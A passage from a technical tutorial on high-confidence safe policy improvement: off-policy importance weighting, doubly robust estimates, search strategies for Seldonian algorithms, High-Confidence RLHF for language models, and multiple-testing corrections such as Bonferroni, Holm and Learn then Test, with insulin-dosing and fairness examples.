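Clopper–Pearson works on outcomes that the candidate itself produced, for instance in a simulator, or when a classifier runs on stored cases. In the insulin example the patient was using other settings, so the test has to reweight the records first. The *importance weight* of an episode is

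w = [ π(a₁|s₁) ÷ β(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ π(a_T|s_T) ÷ β(a_T|s_T) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the candidate takes action a in situation s, β(a|s) is the same probability under the recorded policy, and T is the number of steps.

In a simple example, a policy chooses between settings A and B each day. The recorded policy used A on 80% of days and B on 20%, and the candidate would use A on 40% and B on 60%. Days with A get a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and days with B get 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. If A leads to hypoglycemia on 10% of days and B on 5%, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.07. This equals the rate the candidate would cause, which is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

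The weighted records are noisier than data the candidate produced itself. In this example their variance is 0.105 rather than 0.065, so the test needs about 1.6 times as many days. Over many steps the weights multiply, and Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance can easily grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the recorded policy tosses a fair coin at each step and the candidate prefers one side 60% of the time, a mild change. After 100 steps the average squared weight is 1.04^100, about 50, so 1,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as 20 from the candidate itself. The largest possible weight is 1.2^100, about 80 million, which makes Hoeffding's margin too wide to be useful. Jiang and Li say that practitioners usually use normal approximations for this reason.

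Skew is a problem again here, because weighted harm is mostly zero with a few very large values, so an upper t-bound will tend to be too low. One remedy is to estimate the share of harmless outcomes instead, take a lower bound on it, and subtract that bound from 1. The skew then makes the bound cautious, as it did in the 2015 simulation. Doses that the recorded policy never gave also count as harmful instead of being left out. But the variance in the dosing example rises from 0.105 to about 1.0, so the same margin requires about ten times as many days.

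A *doubly robust* estimate reduces the noise with a model that predicts harm. For a single decision it is

predicted harm under the candidate + w × ( observed harm − predicted harm for the action taken )

When the model is good, the weight multiplies only a small difference between the observed and predicted outcomes. The estimate is right on average even with a bad model, provided that the recorded policy's probabilities are known. Jiang and Li extend this from single decisions to whole episodes. They stress that the model, like the candidate, must not depend on the records in the test. The model can be built from the candidate data, so the records don't need to be split into a third part.

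On Mountain Car, Jiang and Li found that doubly robust estimates led to larger improvements than plain importance weighting, which couldn't approve a policy very different from the one that generated the data. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, the two methods were about equally safe with 5,000 episodes. However, this wasn't a clean safety test, because they tried four data splits, with ten mixtures of the old and new policies for each, and kept whichever had the highest bound.

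The model can't remove the randomness of the outcomes. Jiang and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than a doubly robust one with a perfect model. For rare yes/no harm, even a perfect model may reduce the variance very little. In the dosing example, it would reduce the variance only from 0.105 to 0.104, because nearly all of it comes from whether a given day happens to go badly.

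An estimator that is right on average can still favour the worse policy most of the time. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example with a chain of ten positions. Moving left earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start, while moving right earns nothing until the last position, where each further move right earns 10. The data came from a policy that chose at random for 200 steps per episode. The paper used these data to compare a policy that goes left 99% of the time with a much better one that goes right 99% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, importance weighting preferred the worse policy about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce noise, preferred it about 95% of the time. The random policy seldom reaches the end of the chain, so the data contain few of the 10-point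 rewards that make going right better.

Episodes of different lengths cause a similar error. In another example from Doroudi and colleagues, half the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. The policy that does well in the long episodes earns about 39.5 points per episode, but its typical importance-weighted estimate is 0.01. The other policy earns about 1.4, and its typical estimate is 0.98. Long episodes nearly always get weights close to zero, and the estimate is correct on average only because of a few enormous weights that hardly any sample contains. Doroudi and colleagues propose estimating each length separately and combining the results. This worked much better in their simulations but comes without a guarantee.

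If harm builds up in long episodes, it will disappear from the estimate in the same way, and a t-test will pass the candidate much as it passed the policy with rare disasters. The designer can check for this by averaging the weights on the candidate data, before using any of the safety data. The average should be about 1 when the records cover everything the candidate might do. In the example with two lengths, it would usually be about 0.5, because half the episodes have weights near zero.

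## Producing a candidate that is likely to pass

Once the designer has fixed the test, they can build the search around it. In the earlier example of 1,000 days of records with a standard deviation of 0.4, if 400 days go to the search and 600 to the test, the margin is about 0.027. A candidate then passes only if its estimates on the safety data average −0.027 or lower. Suppose the search picks the setting with the best blood-sugar control among those whose average g on the candidate data is zero or below. Tighter control tends to bring more hypoglycemia, so the chosen setting's average will usually be right at zero. A candidate with a true g of zero is safe, but it passes only 5% of the time. A candidate with a true g of −0.03 passes about 57% of the time, and one with a true g of −0.054, twice the margin below zero, passes about 95% of the time.

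Searching many candidates makes this worse, because the lowest estimate is usually low partly by luck. Suppose the search compares 100 pairs of settings that all have a true g of −0.02. With 400 records, each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, and if the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 will average about −0.07. That pair looks certain to pass, but its true g is still −0.02, so its real chance is about 34%. Otherwise, the algorithm returns No Solution Found for the patient, and the safety data have been used up.

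### The 2015 method

In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues noted that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm could supply the candidate, but they wrote a search that uses the form of the test. For each policy under consideration, it predicts from the candidate data the bound that the test would compute. Harm in that paper meant performance below a floor, so the bound is a lower one. With the t-distribution it is

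predicted lower bound = average − t × s ÷ √m

where the average and the standard deviation s come from the candidate data, but m is the number of records in the safety data. With their split of one to four, m is four times the number of candidate records. A bound that used the number of candidate records instead would have a margin twice as wide as the test's and would rule out policies that could pass.

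The search then gives each policy a score:

- its estimated performance, if the predicted bound is at or above the floor
- the predicted bound itself, otherwise

Among the policies it predicts will pass the safety test, the search picks the one with the best estimated performance. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one closest to passing, which still has to take the test. Thomas and colleagues estimated performance with weighted importance sampling, which is biased but less noisy than ordinary importance sampling.

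With few records, this search still overfits, because it computes the predicted bound from the same records it is optimising. Thomas and colleagues therefore also limited how far the candidate could move from the baseline. Their search considers only *mixed policies*:

mixed(a|s) = α × new(a|s) + (1 − α) × baseline(a|s)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If the baseline takes some action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever the new policy does. A small α limits both overfitting and improvement over the baseline.

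A small α also limits the variance of the importance weights when the data come from the baseline. In the earlier coin example, a policy that chose one side 60% of the time had an average squared weight of about 50 after 100 steps. That policy is a mixture with α = 0.2, which puts 80% weight on the fair coin and 20% on always choosing that side. With α = 0.1, it would choose that side 55% of the time, and the average squared weight would be 1.01^100, or about 2.7. The same 1,000 recorded episodes would then be about as informative as roughly 370 episodes from the candidate itself, instead of 20.

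To choose α, Thomas and colleagues used cross-validation within the candidate data, with as many as 20 parts. They picked the α with the highest average score on the left-out parts, then ran the search again with that α on all the candidate data. This gives a less biased forecast of the test result, because each policy is scored on records that its search did not use. It also takes a lot of computation, since each value of α requires up to 20 complete searches.

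Thomas and colleagues tried the search on Mountain Car, with 100 trials for each of four amounts of data, from 50 to 5,000 episodes. The floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and δ was 0.05. The bound that needs no false assumptions led to safe improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 when they added cross-validation, though they don't plot the latter result. With 5,000 episodes, the search reached an optimal policy without cross-validation under all three bounds they tried, so limiting the distance from the baseline seems to matter mainly when data are scarce. Similarly, in their incremental version of the algorithm, they dropped cross-validation after the first change of policy because continuing it took much longer and improved little.

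### Inflated bounds

Later Seldonian algorithms mostly deal with overfitting in a cruder way. They make the predicted bound deliberately pessimistic. In the tutorial code from UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, the search accepts a policy only if

average of g + 2 × t × s ÷ √m ≤ 0

The test uses the same formula without the factor of 2. In the insulin example, the search would therefore require an average of −0.054 on the candidate data, although the test requires only −0.027 on the safety data.

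The factor of 2 is a rule of thumb. A candidate whose true g is −0.054 passes 95% of the time, but the search has only an estimate of g, which has its own error. If nothing else is known about a single policy, its chance of passing is about 85% when its estimate on the 400 candidate days is −0.054, and 50% when the estimate is −0.027. Both figures are too high when the search has compared many policies. The luckiest of the 100 pairs above met the doubled requirement but still failed about two times in three.

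The doubled margin can also be too pessimistic. It would usually exclude a policy with a true g of −0.03, even though that policy has a better than even chance of passing and may control blood sugar better than any policy at −0.054. A designer with plenty of candidate data could reasonably use a factor below 2, and one with very few records might want a larger one.

The tutorial's optimiser, Powell's method, repeatedly changes the policy's parameters based on the score, and it cannot handle a separate constraint. The tutorial therefore builds the constraint into the score. A policy predicted to pass receives its estimated performance as its score. Any other policy scores −100,000 minus the amount by which its predicted bounds exceed zero. The large penalty ensures that a policy predicted to fail never outscores one predicted to pass. Subtracting the excess gives the optimiser a direction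 to move in, because otherwise all the policies predicted to fail would tie at −100,000.

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) uses the same device in an algorithm called RobinHood. A *contextual bandit* makes one decision per case, such as whether to approve a loan, and receives only the outcome of that decision. "Offline" means it learns from existing records. Users can give RobinHood their own definitions of fairness. Its search doubles the margins and adjusts them to the size of the safety data, and it uses the lowest estimated reward of any policy in place of −100,000.

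Metevier and colleagues tried RobinHood on loan approvals, on predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes, and on a tutoring system that they tested with real users. For the tutoring system, they invented an arithmetic operation and wrote several tutorials to teach it, including one that gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one. They then reweighted the records to imitate a population of 80% men, in which such a tutorial can raise the average score while teaching every woman who uses it the wrong definition. In 50 trials of one version of the loan problem, RobinHood's reward came closer to that of algorithms without a safety test as the data grew. Those algorithms also soon returned fair policies, so this experiment is better evidence of how much reward the safety test sacrifices than of whether the test is needed.

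The paper also proves that if at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare, and some technical conditions hold, the probability that RobinHood returns a policy approaches 1 as the records accumulate. With enough data, every margin shrinks towards zero, including the doubled one. The search then rules out policies that are unsafe or too close to the limit, and the one it picks passes. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't apply if the only safe policies lie exactly on the limit.

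None of these devices changes the error level, because they use only the candidate data. The designer can therefore use biased estimates and invented multipliers here that would be unacceptable in the test. But the prediction has to match the test that will be run. If the test on the 600 days used Hoeffding's inequality, with differences between yes/no labels, its margin would be about 0.1. A search designed for a t-test, with a target of −0.054, would then produce candidates that passed less than 1% of the time.

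### Student grades and simulated insulin

In *Science* in 2019, Thomas and colleagues reported experiments with searches of this kind. One used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's grade average over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. The constraint was that the mean prediction error (predicted grade minus actual grade) for men had to be within 0.05 of that for women.

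Three standard methods, linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, all noticeably overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The paper's two Seldonian variants did not, and their design keeps the gap within 0.05 with approximately 95% probability. A university that used the standard predictions for admissions would have unintentionally favoured men. The constraint is fairly weak, however, because it limits the average error for each group, so large errors for individual women could still cancel out.

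Thomas and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in the related experiment with a grade threshold, described earlier, although a requirement like this could have made the predictions useless.

The insulin experiment used a detailed simulator of human metabolism. Each record was one day, and harm was a measure of low blood sugar that penalised hypoglycemia especially heavily. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran an algorithm that closely resembled their own but had no safety constraint. It used importance sampling to estimate every policy's performance under a reward that penalised low blood sugar, then returned the policy with the highest estimate.

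Over 200 trials, the comparison algorithm often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common, despite the penalty. Some of these settings also made overall performance worse. The Seldonian algorithm never increased low blood sugar and found safe improvements with one to five months of data. With no failures in 200 trials, the failure rate at a given amount of data is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

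The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the test, because the algorithm without the constraint lacked both the safety test and the search that anticipates it. Separating the two would require running the constrained search without the test and counting how many of its candidates were unsafe. Thomas and colleagues presented all of these experiments as proofs of principle and said nobody should treat the learned settings as ready for patients.

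### High-Confidence RLHF

Black-box optimisers such as Powell's method are practical for a policy with two adjustable numbers, or perhaps a few hundred. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that, for this reason, RobinHood's search is hard to apply to large, high-dimensional datasets. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so a Seldonian algorithm for language models needs a different kind of search.

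*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), supplies one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a number so that

probability that people prefer response 1 = 1 ÷ ( 1 + e^−(reward 1 − reward 2) )

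A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to produce high-reward responses, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

A single reward has to represent both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) scores them separately. Annotators judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgments are used to train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgments to train a *cost model*. The language model is then trained to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit, normally zero. But the method doesn't establish how likely the finished model is to exceed that limit.

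High-Confidence RLHF keeps the two models and adds a safety test on held-out prompts. It also replaces the training constraint with a pessimistic one:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

K = 4 × t ÷ √B + 2 × t ÷ √m

where B is the number of responses in a training batch and m is the number of safety prompts. The second term of K is the familiar doubled margin. The first is there because each training step sees only a small batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness in practice.

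To enforce the constraint, the training subtracts λ times the excess from the reward. The algorithm raises λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is below the limit. This is the penalty from the first section, applied during the search. Because the constraint includes the standard deviation, the training also favours models whose costs vary less.

The first term dominates. At δ = 0.1, with 32 responses in a batch and 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.97, of which the final test contributes only t ÷ √4,000, or about 0.02 standard deviations. If B counts the responses on all four processors used in training, K is still about 0.5. The constraint in the search therefore requires an average cost about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations below the limit, some 25 to 50 times the margin the test requires. A model that meets this constraint in training is almost sure to pass, unless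 the held-out prompts are very different from the training prompts.

#### Comparison with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models with each method, using the same reward and cost models for both. When scored by those reward and cost models, the language models trained with High-Confidence RLHF gave fewer harmful responses and were more helpful. When both methods gave a safe response, the one from High-Confidence RLHF earned the higher reward 70% of the time with LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B.

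These scores come from the same models that training optimised against, so an outside judge is more informative. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. With LLaMA3.2-3B, it rated High-Confidence RLHF more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30, with the rest tied. On harmlessness, the count was 46 to 29. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one in helpfulness would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as wide as the gap in harmlessness about 6%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The evidence is therefore stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness, even though harmlessness was the purpose of the method.

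Any improvement must come from the search, since the test doesn't change a model's responses. Safe RLHF might have done just as well with a limit set half a standard deviation lower.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test, and varied the limit on average cost. They ran each setting once and checked the results on a large separate set of prompts.

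| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| High-Confidence RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

One run per setting can't establish a failure rate, as they acknowledge. If Safe RLHF was run with its usual limit of zero throughout, its failure to meet a limit of −9 is unsurprising.

The −9 is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF normally trains its cost model with extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so their cost model learned only from comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so the training doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. The guarantee applies to the model's costs, whether or not they mark that boundary correctly.

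#### The failure-rate check

None of the 30 trials mentioned earlier returned an unsafe model. They used Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the three models, with δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. Each trial ran the whole procedure on 1,000 records resampled from the data.

By the Clopper–Pearson bound, 30 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. With 28 such runs, the bound would have been above 10%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all drew on one pool of data, so the 9.5% doesn't account for how the results might differ with another pool.

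Every candidate passed, as expected when training aims so far below the limit. To check that the test rejects unsafe models, one would have to give it models whose average cost is slightly above the limit and count how many pass. If the test works as stated, about 3 in 30 would pass when their average cost is barely above the limit, and several hundred trials would estimate this rate reasonably precisely. The trials could take little compute, because they need only new samples of safety prompts and no retraining.

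#### Related work since 2025

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) proposed a related algorithm, POSTPI, which also combines policy optimisation with a safety test. It again treats harm as poor performance, as in the 2015 work, but for tasks where nobody can write down the true reward and people's preferences are the only evidence of it.

Two papers from 2026 build on High-Confidence RLHF. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, which has the same first author, aims to control *spectral risk measures*, which are averages that give more weight to the worst outcomes. A limit on ordinary average cost lets many mild responses offset a few terrible ones, and the cost model still scored between 1% and 3% of the 2025 models' responses as harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from the same laboratory at UMass Amherst,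 moves the trade-off between reward and cost from training to when the model generates a response.

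## Testing several candidates at once

The searches described so far each select one candidate, even when others look almost as good. If that candidate fails the safety test, the procedure returns No Solution Found, although one of the others might have passed. The designer can instead test several candidates, but each must then meet a stricter standard, because testing them all at level δ would raise the error rate.

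Whether testing several candidates is worthwhile depends mainly on how well the search can tell good candidates from bad ones. Suppose the search ends with two pairs of insulin settings, one with a true g of −0.05 and the other with a true g of zero. As before, the standard deviation is 0.4 and there are 600 safety days. If the designer tests only the better pair, at δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.027 and the pair passes 92% of the time. If the designer tests both pairs at 0.025 each, the margin grows to 0.032 and the better pair passes 86% of the time. Testing both is preferable unless the search would pick the better pair at least 94% of the time.

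With 100 days of candidate data, each estimate of g has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the pair with the lower estimate is the better one about 81% of the time. Testing that pair alone returns the better settings in about 75% of runs, compared with 86% for testing both. With 400 days, the search picks the better pair 96% of the time, and testing that pair alone returns the better settings in 89% of runs, slightly more often than testing both.

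Designers often keep most of the records for the safety test, so a shortage of candidate data is common in practice. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) argue in *CSPI-MT* that a single choice based on a small fraction of the data tends to be highly unstable, whatever the selection method.

### Four procedures

The procedures below limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of accepting at least one unsafe candidate. Three of them use p-values. A candidate's *p-value* is the smallest error level at which it would pass the safety test, so a candidate with a p-value of 0.02 passes at δ = 0.05 but fails at 0.01. An unsafe candidate has a p-value of u or less with probability at most u.

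As an example, take four candidates, A to D, with p-values of 0.012, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.2, and a total error level of 0.05.

#### Bonferroni

1. List the K candidates before anyone looks at the safety data.
2. Compute a p-value for each.
3. Accept every candidate whose p-value is at most δ/K.

With four candidates the cutoff is 0.0125, so A and B pass. Each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ/K, and there are at most K of them, so these probabilities add up to at most δ. The probability that any unsafe candidate passes is therefore at most δ, whether or not the candidates' results are independent.

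The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the insulin example, it is 0.027 for one candidate, 0.038 for five, 0.046 for 20 and 0.054 for 100. The shares of δ don't have to be equal. A designer with a clear favourite could give it 0.04 and divide the remaining 0.01 among the others, as long as the shares are chosen before the test.

#### Holm

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
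2. Accept the candidate with the smallest p-value if that value is at most δ/K. Otherwise, accept none.
3. Compare the next p-value with δ/(K − 1), the one after with δ/(K − 2), and so on, and stop at the first failure.

Here B passes at 0.0125, A at 0.0167 and C at 0.025, while D fails at 0.05. The probability of accepting any unsafe candidate is still at most δ. Suppose m of the K candidates are unsafe, and consider the first unsafe one that Holm accepts. Holm accepted only safe candidates before it, and there are at most K − m of those, so its cutoff was at most δ/m. The probability that any of the m unsafe candidates has a p-value that small is at most m × δ/m = δ.

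Holm accepts everything that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, without any further assumption. It doesn't make No Solution Found rarer, because both procedures accept a candidate only if the smallest p-value is at most δ/K. But it can give the user more candidates to choose from. If C controls blood sugar better than A or B, Holm lets the physician use it.

#### Fixed-sequence testing

1. Put the candidates in order before anyone looks at the safety data.
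2. Test the first at the full level δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one, also at δ. Stop at the first failure.

In the order A, B, C, D, the first three candidates pass at 0.05, but if D came first, testing would stop there and none would pass. The procedure can accept an unsafe candidate only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order, because it stops at the first failure. Which candidate that is doesn't depend on the safety data, so the probability that it passes is at most δ.

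The order can come from the candidate data or from the problem. Suppose the limit on hypoglycemia is 8% of days, the current settings cause it on 5%, and new settings would cause it on 11%. A policy that uses the new settings on a random share α of days causes it on 5% + α × 6% of days. The designer can test α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, in that order. All the mixtures up to 0.5 are safe, so an error occurs only if the mixture at 0.6 passes by luck.

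Stopping at the first failure is essential, because testing down the list until a candidate passes gives every unsafe candidate a chance to pass by luck. A procedure that does this needs a correction such as Bonferroni's.

#### Simultaneous bounds

Similar candidates tend to pass or fail together, and Bonferroni is then stricter than necessary. The CSPI-MT method uses the correlations between candidates to set a smaller margin. In terms of harm, it works as follows:

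1. Estimate each candidate's g from the safety data, along with the correlations between the estimates.
2. Simulate many sets of random errors with those correlations, and record the largest error in each set, measured in standard errors.
3. Find the value z* that the largest error exceeds in only a share δ of the sets.
4. Accept each candidate whose estimate plus z* standard errors is at or below zero.

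All the bounds hold at the same time unless the largest error exceeds z*, which happens with probability about δ. The simulation assumes normally distributed errors, so the guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonably large sample.

For 20 independent candidates, z* is 2.80, almost the same as Bonferroni's multiplier of 2.81. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, z* falls to about 2.2. In the insulin example, a candidate with a true g of −0.05 would then pass about 81% of the time, compared with 60% under Bonferroni.

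### Learn then Test

These procedures fit into a general scheme from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*. They start with a trained model whose output depends on a few settings, such as the score at which a program reports an object in a photograph. Each combination of settings is a candidate. The scheme computes a valid p-value for the hypothesis that a candidate's harm exceeds the limit, applies any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate, and returns the whole set of accepted candidates. Their theorem states that

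Pr( every accepted candidate meets the limit ) ≥ 1 − δ

where an empty set counts as meeting it.

The user may then deploy any member of the accepted set, including the one that performs best on the same safety data. This is compatible with the rule against choosing and testing on the same records because the correction already covers every candidate. For at least 95% of possible safety datasets (at δ = 0.05), the accepted set contains no unsafe candidate, so any choice from it is safe.

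The theorem covers only harm. The winner's estimated performance will tend to be too high, so the user needs fresh data to estimate it without bias. If the user adjusts the winner afterwards, the result is a new, untested candidate.

Fixed-sequence testing and Holm are special cases of a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues call *sequential graphical testing*. Every candidate starts with a share of δ, and when one passes, its share goes to others according to rules fixed in advance. Fixed-sequence testing gives all of δ to the first candidate and moves it down a list. Holm starts with equal shares and divides the share of each candidate that passes equally among the rest.

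Passing on the error level in this way makes it practical to test very large families of candidates. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned an image classifier that could reject an unfamiliar image or return a set of possible labels. It had two settings with 1,001 values each, giving about a million combinations. With δ = 0.1, Bonferroni would have tested each combination at an error level of about one ten-millionth. They used sequential graphical testing on 8,000 images to find combinations that wrongly rejected at most 5% of ordinary images and left out the correct label for at most 1% of the rest. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the procedure selected a combination that exceeded a limit about 10% of the time, which is the rate δ allows.

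They also give a p-value for harm scored between 0 and 1, which is often much sharper than the bounds for such scores in the earlier table. If n trials show no harm, the p-value is (1 − limit)^n, as it is for yes/no harm. Certifying average harm below 1% at δ = 0.05 therefore takes 299 harmless trials, compared with 862 for empirical Bernstein.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* and the gallbladder study follow the same pattern, with clinical policies and confirmation thresholds as the candidates. One could also apply it to *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger N makes it more likely that a reward model error determines which response is returned, so the designer could test N = 1, 2, 4 and 8 in that order.

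### Twenty policies and five groups

Suppose a hospital has 20 candidate policies and wants one that causes harm in fewer than 1% of cases in each of five patient groups. With 100 combinations of policy and group and a total error level of 0.05, a Bonferroni correction leaves 0.0005 for each test. Certifying a rate below 1% then takes 757 harmless trials per group, because 0.99^757 is just under 0.0005. A single policy tested on a single group would need 299.

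But the hospital can use a smaller correction if it only wants to accept or reject whole policies. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a policy's largest p-value across the groups is itself a valid p-value for the policy. As with several constraints on one candidate, the hospital therefore doesn't have to divide 0.05 by the number of groups, only by the 20 policies. This leaves 0.0025 per policy and requires 597 harmless trials per group. The hospital would need the 757 trials to publish a table of which policies are safe for which groups with at most a 5% chance of any mistake.

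The number of policies has a larger effect on how many cases the hospital needs if it has to try each policy on new ones. It needs 2,985 cases (597 in each of the five groups) if it can run all 20 policies on the same stored cases, and 59,700 if every policy needs its own. If the hospital orders the policies well, fixed-sequence testing would reduce the requirement to 299 harmless trials per group.

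Requiring a policy to pass in every group reduces power. If a policy causes harm in 0.1% of cases in every group, a tenth of the limit, it has only a 5% chance of completing all 2,985 trials without harm. Permitting a few harmful outcomes is therefore even more important here than with a single test.

### False discovery rate

Some procedures give a weaker guarantee, limiting only the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of unsafe candidates among those accepted. For changes to an AI agent, this is the false evolution rate described earlier. The standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kδ/K, and accepts the first k candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, it accepts the first ten if the tenth smallest p-value is at most 0.025, while Holm would require that p-value to be at most about 0.0045. The usual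 proof of the guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or have a suitable form of positive correlation.

This guarantee can be of little use to someone who will deploy just one policy. Suppose a procedure accepts 20 candidates every time and exactly one is always unsafe. Its false discovery rate is 5%, but its family-wise error rate is 100%. A policy picked at random from the 20 would be unsafe 5% of the time, but users pick the policy that performs best, and safety and performance often conflict. If the unsafe insulin settings also give the tightest control of blood sugar, the user could pick them every time.

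A false discovery rate makes more sense when the user deploys all the accepted policies together. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) give a reason for deploying several policies together in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*. When all the records come from one policy, importance weighting gives precise estimates for similar policies and noisy ones for the rest. Similar policies therefore pass the safety test more easily, and each round of improvement stays close to the last. Deploying several different safe policies, with an equal share of the data from each, makes the precision of the estimates more even. In experiments on three problems, this led to fast improvement while performance stayed safe.

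This works only if several good policies exist and differ from one another. Cohen and colleagues illustrated this with a four-by-four grid in which an agent has to reach the opposite corner. Among almost two million policies, many of similar quality chose quite different moves, but policies near the optimum were fewer and more alike. A low false discovery rate is adequate only if the user can tolerate an occasional bad policy, for instance because each policy handles few cases and its harm is reversible.

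### How the methods compare

#### CSPI-MT

CSPI-MT is for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. It uses 20% of the records to choose which cutoffs to test, starting with the one most likely to pass. It then adds others with a higher estimated benefit, as long as all the corrected bounds still look good on that 20%. It tests the chosen cutoffs on the remaining 80%, using simultaneous bounds.

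Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with Thomas and colleagues' 2015 algorithm on simulated data and on records from a French experiment that compared publicly and privately run job counselling for 33,797 unemployed people. At an error level of 0.05, CSPI-MT passed a new policy more than twice as often as the 2015 method with a t-test on two simulated problems, and 50% more often on the French data.

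Most of this gain can't be due to testing several candidates. A version that tested only one cutoff also more than doubled the pass rate on the simulated problems and raised it by 50% on the French data. Both versions used doubly robust estimates, which are less noisy than the importance weighting in the 2015 method. Cho and colleagues recommend testing several cutoffs mainly when the data are noisy, the score predicts benefit poorly, and many people barely respond to the treatment.

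They also ran a simulation in which no cutoff was better than the baseline. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated benefit led to a policy worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time, while the methods with a safety test stayed within the stated error level.

#### SNPL

A follow-up from several of the same researchers, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, goes further and uses the same records to select policies and to test them. The selection must be *stable*, which means that changing any one record can change the probability of any result by at most a small factor. To achieve this, the method adds random noise:

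1. For each policy on a fixed list, compute a lower bound on how comfortably it meets the constraints. Add random noise, and keep the policy if the result exceeds a threshold that is also noisy. Stop after a set number, such as ten.
2. Recompute the bounds for the policies it kept, from the same records but at a stricter error level.
3. Return the best performer among those that still pass, or the baseline if none does.

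The proof limits how much the selection can reveal about the records. If no single record has much influence on which policies survive, the records are almost as good as new ones for testing the survivors. The paper's experiments used a total error level of 0.1, which its formula lowers to about 0.081 for the second step. An error with an 8.1% chance of occurring on new data has at most about a 10% chance on the reused data (about 1.21 times 8.1%, plus 0.15%). The test then has to correct for only ten policies instead of the whole list.

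Cho and colleagues tried SNPL on a technology company's experiment with text messages. The aim was to keep more users without raising the cost of messages by more than half. They had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for selection and testing. In simulated samples of 12,000 records, with bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy 99.3% of the time. Splitting the data or applying a Bonferroni correction to all the policies did so at most 34% of the time. SNPL made no errors in these runs, though the researchers had to judge errors against estimates of the true values.

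The experiment still split the data. The company used most of the roughly 1.2 million records to construct the 2,949 policies, so those records couldn't also be used in the test. SNPL allows data to be reused when choosing from a fixed list of policies, but the list must be built without that data.

SNPL also did much worse on simulated data with a stronger signal. The table shows how often each method returned a new policy from 1,000 records, for lists of different lengths.

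| Method | 500 policies | 1,000 policies | 2,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for the search | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| Bonferroni on all policies | 63% | 54% | 54% |
| SNPL | 19% | 23% | 20% |

When the signal is strong, Bonferroni's wider margin matters less, while SNPL's noise can make it discard good policies. On the two longer lists, the split produced the largest average improvement, though it returned policies slightly less often than Bonferroni did.

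#### Partial changes to the baseline

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) first find a set of policies that look nearly equally good. Where these policies disagree about whether to treat a person, a candidate can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. A bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so, and five values of the bonus give up to five candidates. The method tests each at δ/5 and returns the first that passes.

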